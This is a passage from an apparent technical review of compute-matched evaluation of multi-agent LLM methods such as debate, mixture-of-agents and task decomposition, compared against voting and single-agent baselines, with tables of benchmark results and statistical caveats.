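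If debate loses to this baseline, that is informative, but a win shows less than a win over a vote would. The final call already lets the model compare separate attempts, which is part of what debate does, so the comparison tests whether further rounds add anything to a single reading of those attempts. An evaluator who wants a baseline without that reading can choose the sample most similar to the others by some fixed measure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's software includes this option.

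### Four kinds of comparison

PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is a framework for deciding which conclusions each of these comparisons supports. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposed it in a single-author preprint in November 2026. It sorts comparisons into four categories:

| Category | Baseline | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy pass | Whether the scheme beats a single call | Whether extra compute explains the gain |
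| B | Two or more samples, usually a vote, with no resource verified as equal | Whether the scheme beats repeated sampling | Whether the scheme won by using more compute |
| C | A baseline held to the same declared budget or ceiling | How the two compare under that limit | Other budgets and other units |
| D | A curve of accuracy against compute, read at the scheme's cost | The gap between the scheme and the curve | Whether an untested baseline would do better |

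The categories describe what an evaluator matched and do not rank the baselines by strength. A category B baseline that votes over 40 samples may be much harder to beat than a category C baseline whose matched budget is too small for the model to finish its reasoning.

The framework also needs a definition of a single model working without structure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi bases this definition on threads. A thread is a sequence of calls, each of which reads only the task and the earlier outputs of the same thread. A system is non-communicating if no call reads another thread and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the threads' outputs into the final answer. One long chain, a vote over samples and a vote over long chains all qualify. Best-of-k also qualifies if each check reads only one candidate, since the check then extends that candidate's thread, but not if one call reads all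 k samples.

The single-model frontier f(B) is the highest expected accuracy that any non-communicating system can reach with an expected compute of at most B. Despite its name, the frontier can include votes across different models if the scheme uses those models too. Because B limits average compute, a system on the frontier may stop early on easy questions and use the saved compute on hard ones.

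With this definition, the raw gain of a scheme over a greedy pass splits into two parts. If the scheme uses compute B and has accuracy p_S, and the greedy pass has accuracy p_G, then

p_S − p_G = [p_S − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G].

The first bracket is the coordination effect, and the second is the compute-scaling effect, the gain a single model could have got from the same budget. The equation is true by construction because f(B) cancels out. It compares the scheme with the best alternative use of its compute, but it doesn't show what inside the scheme caused the gain.

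### Why the direction of a mismatch matters

Evaluators can rarely match compute exactly, but they often don't need to. If a baseline uses no more compute than the scheme and is at least as accurate, then the frontier at the scheme's budget is at least as high as the baseline, so the scheme can't be above the frontier. Such a baseline rules out a positive coordination effect, and giving the baseline more compute wouldn't change that conclusion.

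To support a claimed gain, the evaluator needs a baseline that uses at least as much compute as the scheme. If the scheme beats a baseline that used less compute, or loses to one that used more, the result is inconclusive because the extra compute might explain the whole difference in performance.

This rule follows from the definition of the frontier, so it doesn't depend on the preprint's data. It applies separately to each measure of compute, such as tokens or time. One long chain might beat a debate that uses the same number of tokens but takes a third of the time. The debate would then offer no gain at equal tokens, but it could still be the better choice for someone with a deadline.

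### The rule applied to debate and voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting on seven benchmarks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the voting method counted these first answers. In each of two debate rounds, every copy read all the answers and revised its own, and a final vote followed. Voting took 5 calls per question and debate took 15, including the same 5.

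Averaged over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the accuracies were:

- single run: 0.670
- vote over five samples: 0.747
- debate: 0.715

The debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single run but 3.1 points lower than the vote. The vote was the first stage of the debate, so it used strictly less of every resource, and the rule applies whichever unit the evaluator prefers. The frontier is at least 0.747, so the coordination effect is −3.1 points or lower and the compute-scaling effect is at least 7.6 points.

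The gap between the vote and the debate varies widely across the 14 pairs. It is largest for simple arithmetic with Qwen, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without the arithmetic benchmark, the debate's average deficit shrinks from 3.1 points to about 1.2. The debate beat the vote in 6 pairs, but the vote used a third as many calls, so these six don't establish a gain, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes them as undetermined. Settling them would require a vote that uses as many tokens as the debate, which is roughly 35 to 40 samples by the formula in the previous section, if questions and answers are about equally long.

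These figures also don't show how far the debate is below the frontier, because a measured baseline is only a lower bound on what the best single-model policy could achieve. An untried prompt, budget split or stopping rule might do much better than a five-sample vote. Without further assumptions, the frontier in this example could be anywhere from 0.747 to 1, so the coordination effect could be from −28.5 to −3.1 points.

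Because of this bound, a single baseline that performs at least as well as the scheme is enough to show that the scheme has no advantage. If the scheme beats every baseline the evaluator tried, they can report only that result, and not that the scheme beats the best single-model policy. The result is more convincing the harder they tried to make those baselines strong.

### Running and reporting the comparison

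The evaluator should choose the unit to match before seeing any results. The example debate was equivalent to between 3 and 12 samples depending on the unit, so someone who chooses afterwards can often find one that gives the answer they want. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also asks evaluators to mark unmeasured resources as missing instead of estimating them.

Researchers should give both sides the same models, tools and verifiers, and put about the same effort into each side's prompts. They naturally spend more time on the method they are proposing. The preprint cites Qineng Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that a single agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion scheme. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that on some datasets, a prompt asking the model to plan first did better under voting than the standard prompt.

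Searching over many versions of a scheme creates a similar advantage. In a simulation of 20 candidate schemes with no real gain, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that an evaluator who ignored the search would certify a gain 24.6% of the time. Keeping the choice of scheme separate from the final test reduced this to 2.0%. The baseline needs the same protection, since the best of ten baseline settings on one test set will look better than it is. An evaluator can choose the setting on half of the questions and measure it on the other half, or fit a curve through all the budgets. Requiring that this curve never falls as the budget grows makes sense, because a system can always leave part of its budget unused.

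Testing several budgets also shows where a ranking changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with six debating agents, debate and voting were identical for the first six queries because the first round of debate was a six-sample vote. A test at that budget would have shown a tie, but each query after the sixth helped debate less than it helped voting.

*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) plots performance against both token cost and delay, which is a good way to present such results. However, it compares multi-agent systems only with one another, so its curves can't show whether several agents are better than one.

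Finally, the comparison needs an interval that takes account of the questions being the same for both systems. A paired bootstrap does this in three steps:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, with replacement and of the same size.
2. Recompute the difference between the two systems on those questions, including any fitted curve.
3. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

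Testing both systems on the same questions makes the comparison more precise because they tend to fail on the same hard ones, and that shared variation cancels out of the difference between their scores. If both are right about 73% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 840 questions are enough for a three-point difference to exceed the 95% margin of error. With separate sets of questions, each system would need about 1,680. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, which gives a margin of about 16 points under the same assumptions, so the 13-point lead of Summary over one long chain on Qwen3-8B could easily be chance.

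## Multi-agent debate measured against equal-compute sampling

The evidence for multi-agent debate starts with tests that Du and colleagues ran on ChatGPT. Three copies of the model debated for two rounds. The baselines were a single answer, a single model that criticised and revised its own answer, and, on the reasoning tasks, a majority vote over three answers. Debate scored highest on every task, including these four:

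| Task | Single answer | Self-revision | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six two-digit numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |

Du and colleagues also found questions on which every agent was wrong at first but the debate ended in the right answer. A vote can't do that, because it can only pick an answer that appears in at least one sample.

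On GSM8K, Du and colleagues used 100 questions, and debate's four-point lead over voting is less than one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. The lead of almost 13 points on arithmetic is about 2.5 standard errors and harder to attribute to chance. But the vote used only three calls, far fewer than the debate. Du and colleagues did not test voting on MMLU, although its multiple-choice answers are easy to count.

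### The first equal-compute tests

Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts, three agents and two rounds of debate. They used one version of GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and all 1,319 test questions, and gave the vote as many responses as the debate. A single answer scored 76.7%. The other results were:

| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
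| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (after one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (after two rounds) |

On the full test set, debate's lead over the three-answer vote shrank from four points to half a point. With nine responses each, the vote led by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions. Going from six to nine responses raised the vote's accuracy by 2.9 points and slightly lowered debate's.

The comparison matched the number of responses, not the number of tokens. If questions and answers are equally long, this debate is equivalent to at least 15 samples under the formula for token-equivalent samples. The vote therefore used less compute and was more accurate, so there is no reason to prefer debate on this benchmark.

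Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as a way to make several answers consistent, like a vote in which the model counts the answers. They base this broad conclusion on one model and one debate format. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that Huang and colleagues compared the methods only on grade-school maths and did not search for the best number of agents and rounds.

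Wang and colleagues had already tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (questions that require a known theorem), a set of common-sense questions, and HotpotQA. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, six agents debating over three rounds made 18 queries and the vote made 20, but the debate used far more tokens.

Voting generally did better than the other methods on four of the five datasets and about as well on HotpotQA. Accuracy under debate levelled off as the budget grew, and Wang and colleagues report that it can fall. Adding rounds to a disappointing debate may therefore make the answers worse.

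These results all come from models released in 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4. Later models may differ in how well they read and criticise one another's work, so the results may not hold for them.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies published between 2024 and 2026, with 516 multi-agent configurations in all. Some are debates. Others are systems in which an orchestrating model assigns work, or in which software searches for a good arrangement of agents. Five of the studies compare the same configurations with both a single pass and a sampled baseline, usually a vote. The mean differences, in percentage points, are:

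| Study | Configurations | Against a single pass | Against the sampled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 14 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Smit and colleagues | 28 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | 107 | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Ke and colleagues | 29 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 140 | −5.6 | −7.3 |

The right-hand column is lower in every row, as it must be wherever voting beats a single pass. Both columns use the same multi-agent score, so they differ only by how much the baseline improved.

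Of these 318 configurations, 123 beat a single pass, but 53 of those 123 tied with or lost to the sampled baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of the 53 had a lead over the single pass that clearly exceeded noise. The other 70 beat the sampled baseline, but that doesn't make them gains at equal compute, because the baseline often used less compute or nobody recorded how much it used. Only seven configurations in these five studies beat the sampled baseline with less recorded compute.

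Eight of the nine studies have a sampled baseline or one with a matched budget. Across their 474 comparisons, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than the baselines on average, and they averaged lower in all eight studies. The average gap was 5.1 points where the baseline was a vote or another sampled method, but only 1.2 points where researchers had set a common limit on thinking tokens or iterations. The two groups contain different models, tasks and schemes, so this difference doesn't show that matching the budgets favours multi-agent systems. Most of the comparisons behind the 4.2-point average were not strictly equal-compute.

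Debate systems beat the sampled baseline in only 19% of the comparisons from Zhang and colleagues, 21% from Smit and colleagues, and 17% from Yongjin Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues limited both voting and debate to a maximum of 16 generated answers.

There are good reasons not to read −4.2 points as the general effect of adding agents:

- **Selection of studies.** Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol, then screened seven more papers and kept four. Six of the nine set out as sceptical audits.
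- **Weight of one study.** Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 configurations and have the lowest average. Without them the mean difference is −2.9 points.
- **A flattering baseline.** Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best baseline score they saw across several runs, which biases the comparison against the multi-agent systems.
- **Noise.** In 268 of the 474 comparisons, the difference is within the estimated margin of error. The multi-agent system is clearly behind in 171 and clearly ahead in 35.

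In a statistical model of the 474 comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes 93% of the variation to differences among configurations within the same study. The average effect is −0.195 in log odds, with a 95% interval from −0.323 to −0.067. If the baseline scores 70%, that average corresponds to a multi-agent score of about 66%.

For a new study, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.515 to +0.125. With the same baseline, that means an average score between 58% and 73%. For a single new configuration, the range is about 36% to 87%. So the audit gives a reason to expect no gain from an untested scheme, but it can't replace testing that scheme.

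### Debate on MMLU-Pro at measured token cost

Any mismatches in the original studies also affect the audit. To avoid them, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment and counted the tokens in every call. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Five agents debated for three rounds.

The test also included a second scheme, mixture-of-agents, which arranges calls in layers. Several copies of the model answer the question, copies in any further layer read the previous layer's answers and write new ones, and a final call combines the latest answers into one response.

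| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 55.0% | about 19,200 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Debate scored 16 points higher than a single pass but 1.5 points lower (before rounding) than the vote, which used 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for debate's difference from the vote runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could have a small benefit or a larger loss. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later extended the pool to 24 samples, enough to match the debate's full compute, the vote's lead grew to 2.6 points.

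Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, with an interval for the difference of −11.8 to −2.8.

According to the logs, a vote over the agents' first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and scored 0.8 points lower, a difference well within noise. The two rounds of discussion therefore used most of the tokens and added little or no accuracy.

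In the fourth row of the table, each agent received messages from debates about different questions, cut or repeated to the same length in characters. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. With 250 questions, this difference is too small to show that the content of the messages mattered.

The experiment used one small model, which is its main weakness. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain over a single pass. It counted calls that hit the token limit or gave no readable answer as wrong, and only a vote or a debate can recover from one failed call.

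### Evidence that several agents beat voting

Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 1,000 questions, they tested 12 debate settings, 15 mixture-of-agents settings, and votes over 5, 10 and 20 samples, all within about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought. The single chain scored 64.3%, the best vote (10 samples) 68.7%, the best debate (four agents, two rounds) 70.0%, and the best mixture (five copies, four layers) 71.4%. They therefore claim that at an equal budget, debate beats voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beats it by 2.7.

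In the audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes both results as undetermined because they were read from a plot of accuracy against compute at roughly comparable points, not from systems matched on compute. This description is fair, since the 1.3- and 2.7-point differences are between each method's best scores anywhere in the range, which come from systems that use different amounts of compute.

Whether the difference in cost explains the gains is a separate matter, and it can be estimated from the designs. Wunderlich and colleagues measure cost as estimated running time, which includes both the arithmetic and the time needed to move the model's weights out of memory. Under their formulas, one output token costs as much as about 12.5 input tokens. Their measure therefore treats reading as cheap, unlike a count of total tokens. With the questions and answers of 500 tokens used in the earlier examples,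 the systems cost roughly as much as this many samples:

| System | Accuracy | By running time | By total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 10 samples | 68.7% | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture, three copies, two layers | 70.1% | 4 | 5.5 |
| Debate, four agents, two rounds | 70.0% | 9 | 14 |
| Mixture, five copies, four layers | 71.4% | 20 | 44 |

The vote over 20 samples scored no higher than the vote over 10, so voting had at least as much compute available as the debate did, in any unit. Voting also had at least as much running time available as the largest mixture, but that mixture used more than twice as many total tokens as any vote in the experiment. The objection therefore has force against the 2.7-point figure if compute is measured in tokens, and little force otherwise.

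The small mixture in the table scored 1.4 points higher than the vote over 10 samples with about half the compute, so extra compute can't explain its lead.

The leads could also be due to chance, which is a more serious problem. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. If two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is around 2.8 points. The leads of 1.3 and 1.4 points are well within that margin, and the lead of 2.7 points is just within it.

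Trying more settings for debate than for voting also favors debate. Under the same assumption about correlation, and if all settings of a method were equally good, picking the best of 12 debate settings and the best of three voting settings would give debate an expected lead of about 0.8 points even if it were no better than voting.

Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error overlap and rely on the overall pattern. Mixture settings of many sizes were consistently close to the best accuracy for the compute they used, and mixture-of-agents also did well on BBH, a second collection of reasoning tasks. Because the settings were tested on the same 1,000 questions, the chance selection of those questions could affect all their results in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The BBH result is better evidence because it comes from different questions.

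On balance, this is evidence that a vote is not always the best use of a moderate budget. It supports the small mixture but gives little support to longer discussion. The small mixture is three independent samples and a final call that reads them, which is almost the same as the summarising baseline that Iacobacci and colleagues favoured. Adding rounds of debate lowered accuracy with two agents and made no visible difference with more agents, and the best debates had only two rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues themselves recommend voting when the budget is no more than about three chains of thought.

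The two experiments can also be compared on a single model, because Wunderlich and colleagues repeated theirs with Llama 3.1 8B. Their five-copy, four-layer mixture scored 51.2%, close to the 50.8% in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test. But none of their methods, including voting, reached 53% with this model, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's vote scored 58.1% and the debate 56.7%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test had only 250 questions, so part of that difference may be luck. The rest presumably comes from details such as prompts, answer extraction and the compression of the model's weights. The voting baseline differs by about five points between the two experiments, which is more than any lead either paper reports for debate.

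### Why discussion can lower accuracy

Voting works because independent samples make partly different mistakes, which then cancel out. When agents read one another's answers, their mistakes become more alike. If K answers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information for an average as

K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones.

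A model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that agents can lose the benefit of voting without getting worse individually. In each round, every agent has some chance of copying another agent chosen at random. Right and wrong answers spread in proportion to how common they are, so each agent's expected accuracy stays the same. But the copying continues until everyone agrees, and the unanimous answer is right only as often as a single sample. For five agents who are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, accuracy falls from 68% with an independent vote to 60%.

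Wang and colleagues measured this loss of variety in GPT-3.5 by computing the entropy of the answers in each round, which is high when answers are spread out and zero when they are identical. Entropy fell from round to round in debate but not in independent sampling. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so agreement among debaters is a poor sign that they are right.

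*The Cost of Consensus* looks at this behaviour more closely in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Ten copies of one model worked on hard maths or science questions for three rounds. In the debates, each copy read the answers of the other nine. In the comparison condition, each copy got the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was never more accurate.

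The study separates three ways in which the debates went wrong, and each was worst in a different model or setting:

- **Conformity.** Agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases.
- **Abandoned answers.** Reading other agents' reasoning turned correct answers into wrong ones at rates of up to 70.0%.
- **Outvoted answers.** The share of questions where some agent had the right answer exceeded the share where the final vote was right by up to 32.3 points.

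These are maximum values and should be interpreted with care, because moving to the majority is harmless when the majority is right, and correct answers can lose votes even without debate. Among the 100 independent GPT-4 samples for the Game of 24 puzzles, the rate at which a correct answer appeared was 39 points higher than the rate at which it was chosen. The comparison with isolated revision is firmer evidence, because both conditions used the same number of agents and the same instruction. But the agents saw only shortened versions of one another's reasoning, about 140 tokens each, so a debate with full arguments might go better.

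Conformity can lower accuracy even if agents are persuaded in the right direction more easily than in the wrong one. Say that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 20% chance of giving it up. If 75% of agents start out right, then 7.5% of all agents improve and 15% get worse, so accuracy drops to 67.5%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's notation, accuracy moves towards

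p* = a/(a + b),

where a is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and b is the chance of abandoning a right one. Here p* is 60%. A group that starts below 60% gains from the discussion and a group that starts above it loses, simply because a more accurate group has more right answers to give up.

Real agents don't switch answers at constant rates, and some would do so without reading anyone else's. An evaluator who wants to attribute switching to persuasion therefore needs a control group that answers again without communicating.

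Such controls matter because revision alone can lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to 200 GSM8K questions, without other agents or outside feedback, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. They attribute this to the model's inability to judge whether its reasoning is correct. A model in a debate has the same difficulty and must also judge other agents' reasoning.

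The evidence is mixed on whether restoring variety helps, as it should if lost variety is the cause. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that ordinary debate usually did worse than voting, but that debate with more varied starting answers and votes weighted by confidence beat both. In *The Cost of Consensus*, however, greater initial variety made agents conform more. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two others' messages, so reducing the number of messages didn't prevent it.

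### Results on newer models

The direct tests above used older or smaller models: ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the early work, and open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in the 2026 experiments. Wunderlich and colleagues say they left out reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. Such models could be better at spotting a flawed argument, but they could also gain less from debate because they already do much of the checking on their own.

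Tran and Kiela's tests at equal thinking budgets included reasoning models and compared several designs, one of which was debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that debate scored 0.2 points higher than a single agent on average in these tests. That average includes the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which cut reasoning short for both systems.

The audit also covers some newer commercial models, including GPT-5 in work by Jwalapuram and colleagues, but those results concern multi-agent systems in general rather than debate.

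Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites two further comparisons from 2026. In a paper on small language models, Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models from eleven families of developers and found that debate often tied with or trailed majority voting when both could generate the same amount of text. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings when they gave both methods context windows of the same size.

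Noise is still a problem with newer models. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks. Two equivalent configurations differed by 10 points in the first run of 100 tasks and by none in the second. In another comparison, an 18-point lead did not reappear when they repeated the run.

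## Task decomposition and recursive calls measured at equal compute

In a debate, every agent works on the whole question, whereas a decomposition scheme gives each call a different part. Decomposition might therefore find answers that no number of independent attempts would reach, but it can also lose information each time one call passes its output to the next. Tran and Kiela's experiment, cited earlier for its token counts and debate results, tests this trade-off at a fixed thinking budget.

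### One thinking budget for a single agent and five multi-agent designs

Tran and Kiela used FRAMES and MuSiQue, keeping only the MuSiQue questions that depend on a chain of four facts. The published prompts contain the question but no documents, so the models had to recall the facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5.

The single agent spends the whole thinking budget B in one call. The main alternative is a sequential pipeline:

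1. A planner splits the question into as few steps as possible, without answering it.
2. Each of k workers takes one step, with a budget of B/k. Workers see the question, the plan and the output of earlier steps.
3. An aggregator reads the outputs and states the final answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself.

Tran and Kiela consider this pipeline the closest multi-agent counterpart to a single chain of thought because both reason in series, although the pipeline has to pass its intermediate results in messages. The other designs are parallel subtasks, four parallel roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic), a debate between two agents, and an ensemble in which a judge picks one of several independent answers.

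Averaged over the four models and two datasets, the accuracies were:

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
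| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The pipeline leads by 7.4 points at 100 tokens. The single agent is slightly ahead at 500 tokens and leads by 3 to 4 points from 1,000 tokens on.

Tran and Kiela discount the result at 100 tokens because the models can't reason usefully with so few tokens. Another reason to discount it is that almost half of the pipeline's average lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the pipeline scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. The pipeline also exceeded the budget there, with 281 reported thinking tokens against 84 for the single agent. On the two open models, where Tran and Kiela could enforce the cap, the pipeline's average lead was only 2.1 points.

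At larger budgets, the single agent often scored higher while using fewer thinking tokens. On MuSiQue, with a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, DeepSeek scored 41.7% alone using 724 and 32.7% in the pipeline using 1,124. Leaving prompt tokens out of the budget favours the pipeline, because it processes the question, the plan and the earlier outputs again at each step.

The reported confidence intervals don't reliably show whether these leads are real. For Qwen3 alone on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the 95% interval runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, but sampling 1,175 questions by itself gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. A few of the reported intervals don't contain the score they were calculated for.

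Tran and Kiela's error analysis allows a better test, because it counts how often each system was right on the same 1,175 questions:

| Model, 1,000 tokens | Both right | Only single agent right | Only pipeline right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 265 | 124 | 72 | 714 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 209 | 96 | 60 | 810 |

The single agent leads by 4.4 points with Gemini and 3.1 with Qwen3, with margins of error of about 2.3 and 2.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead. The 72 questions that only the pipeline answered correctly are weaker evidence of a special ability than they seem, because two runs of the same agent would also disagree on some questions.

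The reasoning logs show that Gemini's pipeline drifted from the question and lost correct answers during handovers. The pipeline mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed. But in 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning and was missing from its final response. The single agent lost an answer this way in 9 of the 72 cases that only the pipeline got right.

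The gap between the single agent and the other designs narrowed as the budget grew. At 10,000 tokens, roles, debate and the ensemble all averaged within a point of the single agent, but on the open models they used 2.6 to 4.5 times as many thinking tokens.

Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is the clearest exception to the single agent's advantage. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than the single agent at every budget. But at the largest budget, the reported thinking-token count was 6,615 for debate and 1,522 for the single agent, so the extra compute may explain the lead. Tran and Kiela also prompted a single agent to compare several interpretations of the question before answering. At a budget of 5,000 tokens, this version scored 45.5% and debate scored 47.0%, but debate used about twice as many tokens.

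The single agent could probably have done even better. It produced one chain at temperature zero and usually left most of a large budget unused. A vote over several chains would have been a natural use for the rest, but Tran and Kiela didn't test one.

Stronger models may lose less performance from handovers. Without a thinking limit, the single agent and the pipeline scored within 0.3 points of each other on four of five Gemini versions, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview (49.1% and 48.9%). Small gaps warrant caution, however, because changing the thinking limit moved one model's score by more than most of the differences between designs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run as a single agent, scored 29.6% without a limit and 34.0% with a 500-token budget.

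These results all come from questions answered from memory. In about 60% to 70% of the MuSiQue cases, neither system was right, and the correct answer almost never appeared in either one's reasoning. Presumably the model often didn't know one of the facts, which planning can't fix. Tran and Kiela left out tools, so a pipeline whose workers can look things up might do better. They also deliberately damaged the single agent's reasoning to see when the pipeline would outperform it, which the next section covers.

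### Prompts that ask for decomposition

A single model can also decompose a question on its own. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks the question into subquestions, answers them and combines the answers. In plan-and-solve prompting, it writes a plan before the solution. In their work on token economies, Wang and colleagues compared these two methods and progressive hints with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. With progressive hints, the model sees its earlier answers as hints for the next attempt.

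Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each of the five datasets in their debate experiment. Least-to-most and plan-and-solve both end in a complete answer, so they could take a majority vote over samples from either. With token budgets equal, the comparison is then between the prompts.

The ordinary prompt with voting did best in most cases. Plan-and-solve with voting beat it on HotpotQA, and progressive hints generally did worst. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains reported for these methods came mainly from larger budgets. That seems right in general, but with only 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is too wide to rule out a modest benefit from planning.

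### Tree search on the Game of 24

Tree-of-thoughts prompting did better, at least on one puzzle, the Game of 24. The model proposes several next steps, evaluates the resulting positions and continues from the most promising ones. Each step in the game combines two of the remaining numbers, and a bad first step can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the same 100 puzzles for which GPT-4's independent samples often contained a right answer that the vote did not choose. These are the main results, with up to five positions kept at each step of the search:

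| Method | Top answer right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 independent samples | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4, tree search | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 independent samples | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4 proposes steps, GPT-3.5 evaluates them | 68% | 72% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because a program can check the answers. There, tree search leads by 20 points with GPT-4 and trails by 11 with GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues state that simple sampling is the better choice for GPT-3.5, but this holds only if a checker is available, because tree search was still much better at choosing a single answer.

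They also report that tree search with GPT-4 stays ahead after accounting for the compute it uses, because the other methods stop improving early. That argument is strongest against voting. With a checker, more samples can keep finding new solutions, so the comparison depends on how many samples could be drawn with the same compute as the search.

Using GPT-4 for both proposing and evaluating cost $159.87 for the 100 puzzles, or $1.60 each. At the prices Wang and colleagues give, that would buy about 27,000 output tokens per puzzle, which may be more tokens than the 100 samples used. So part of the 20-point lead could come from extra spending.

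The version with GPT-3.5 as evaluator is more convincing. It cost $33.53, or about 34 cents per puzzle, which would buy around 5,600 output tokens from GPT-4. A hundred GPT-4 samples would cost more than that if they averaged over 56 tokens, which they probably do, since each contains three calculations and a final expression. Yet the search found a right answer for 72% of the puzzles, compared with 56% for the samples, so it probably used the money better on this type of puzzle.

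When Wang and colleagues replaced the evaluator with random choices, the share of puzzles with any right answer fell to 4%. Splitting a puzzle into steps helped little unless the model could recognise which steps were promising.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Self-repair of code is also a multi-step scheme, in which a model writes a program, runs it against tests, explains any failure and writes a corrected version. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked whether using the same budget to write new programs from scratch would work better.

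The experiments tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on APPS, a harder set that includes competition problems. If a model writes n programs and r repairs of each, the baseline samples n + nr independent programs. A problem counts as solved if any program passes the tests, which both methods can use.

For GPT-4 on APPS, how the budget was divided made a difference:

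- Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 independent programs.
- Two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 independent programs.

On APPS, the best setting gave GPT-4 a relative gain of 8%. GPT-3.5 gained little, and only when it started from many programs. Olausson and colleagues conclude that variety among the initial programs matters more than the number of repairs, because it raises the chance that one program is close to correct.

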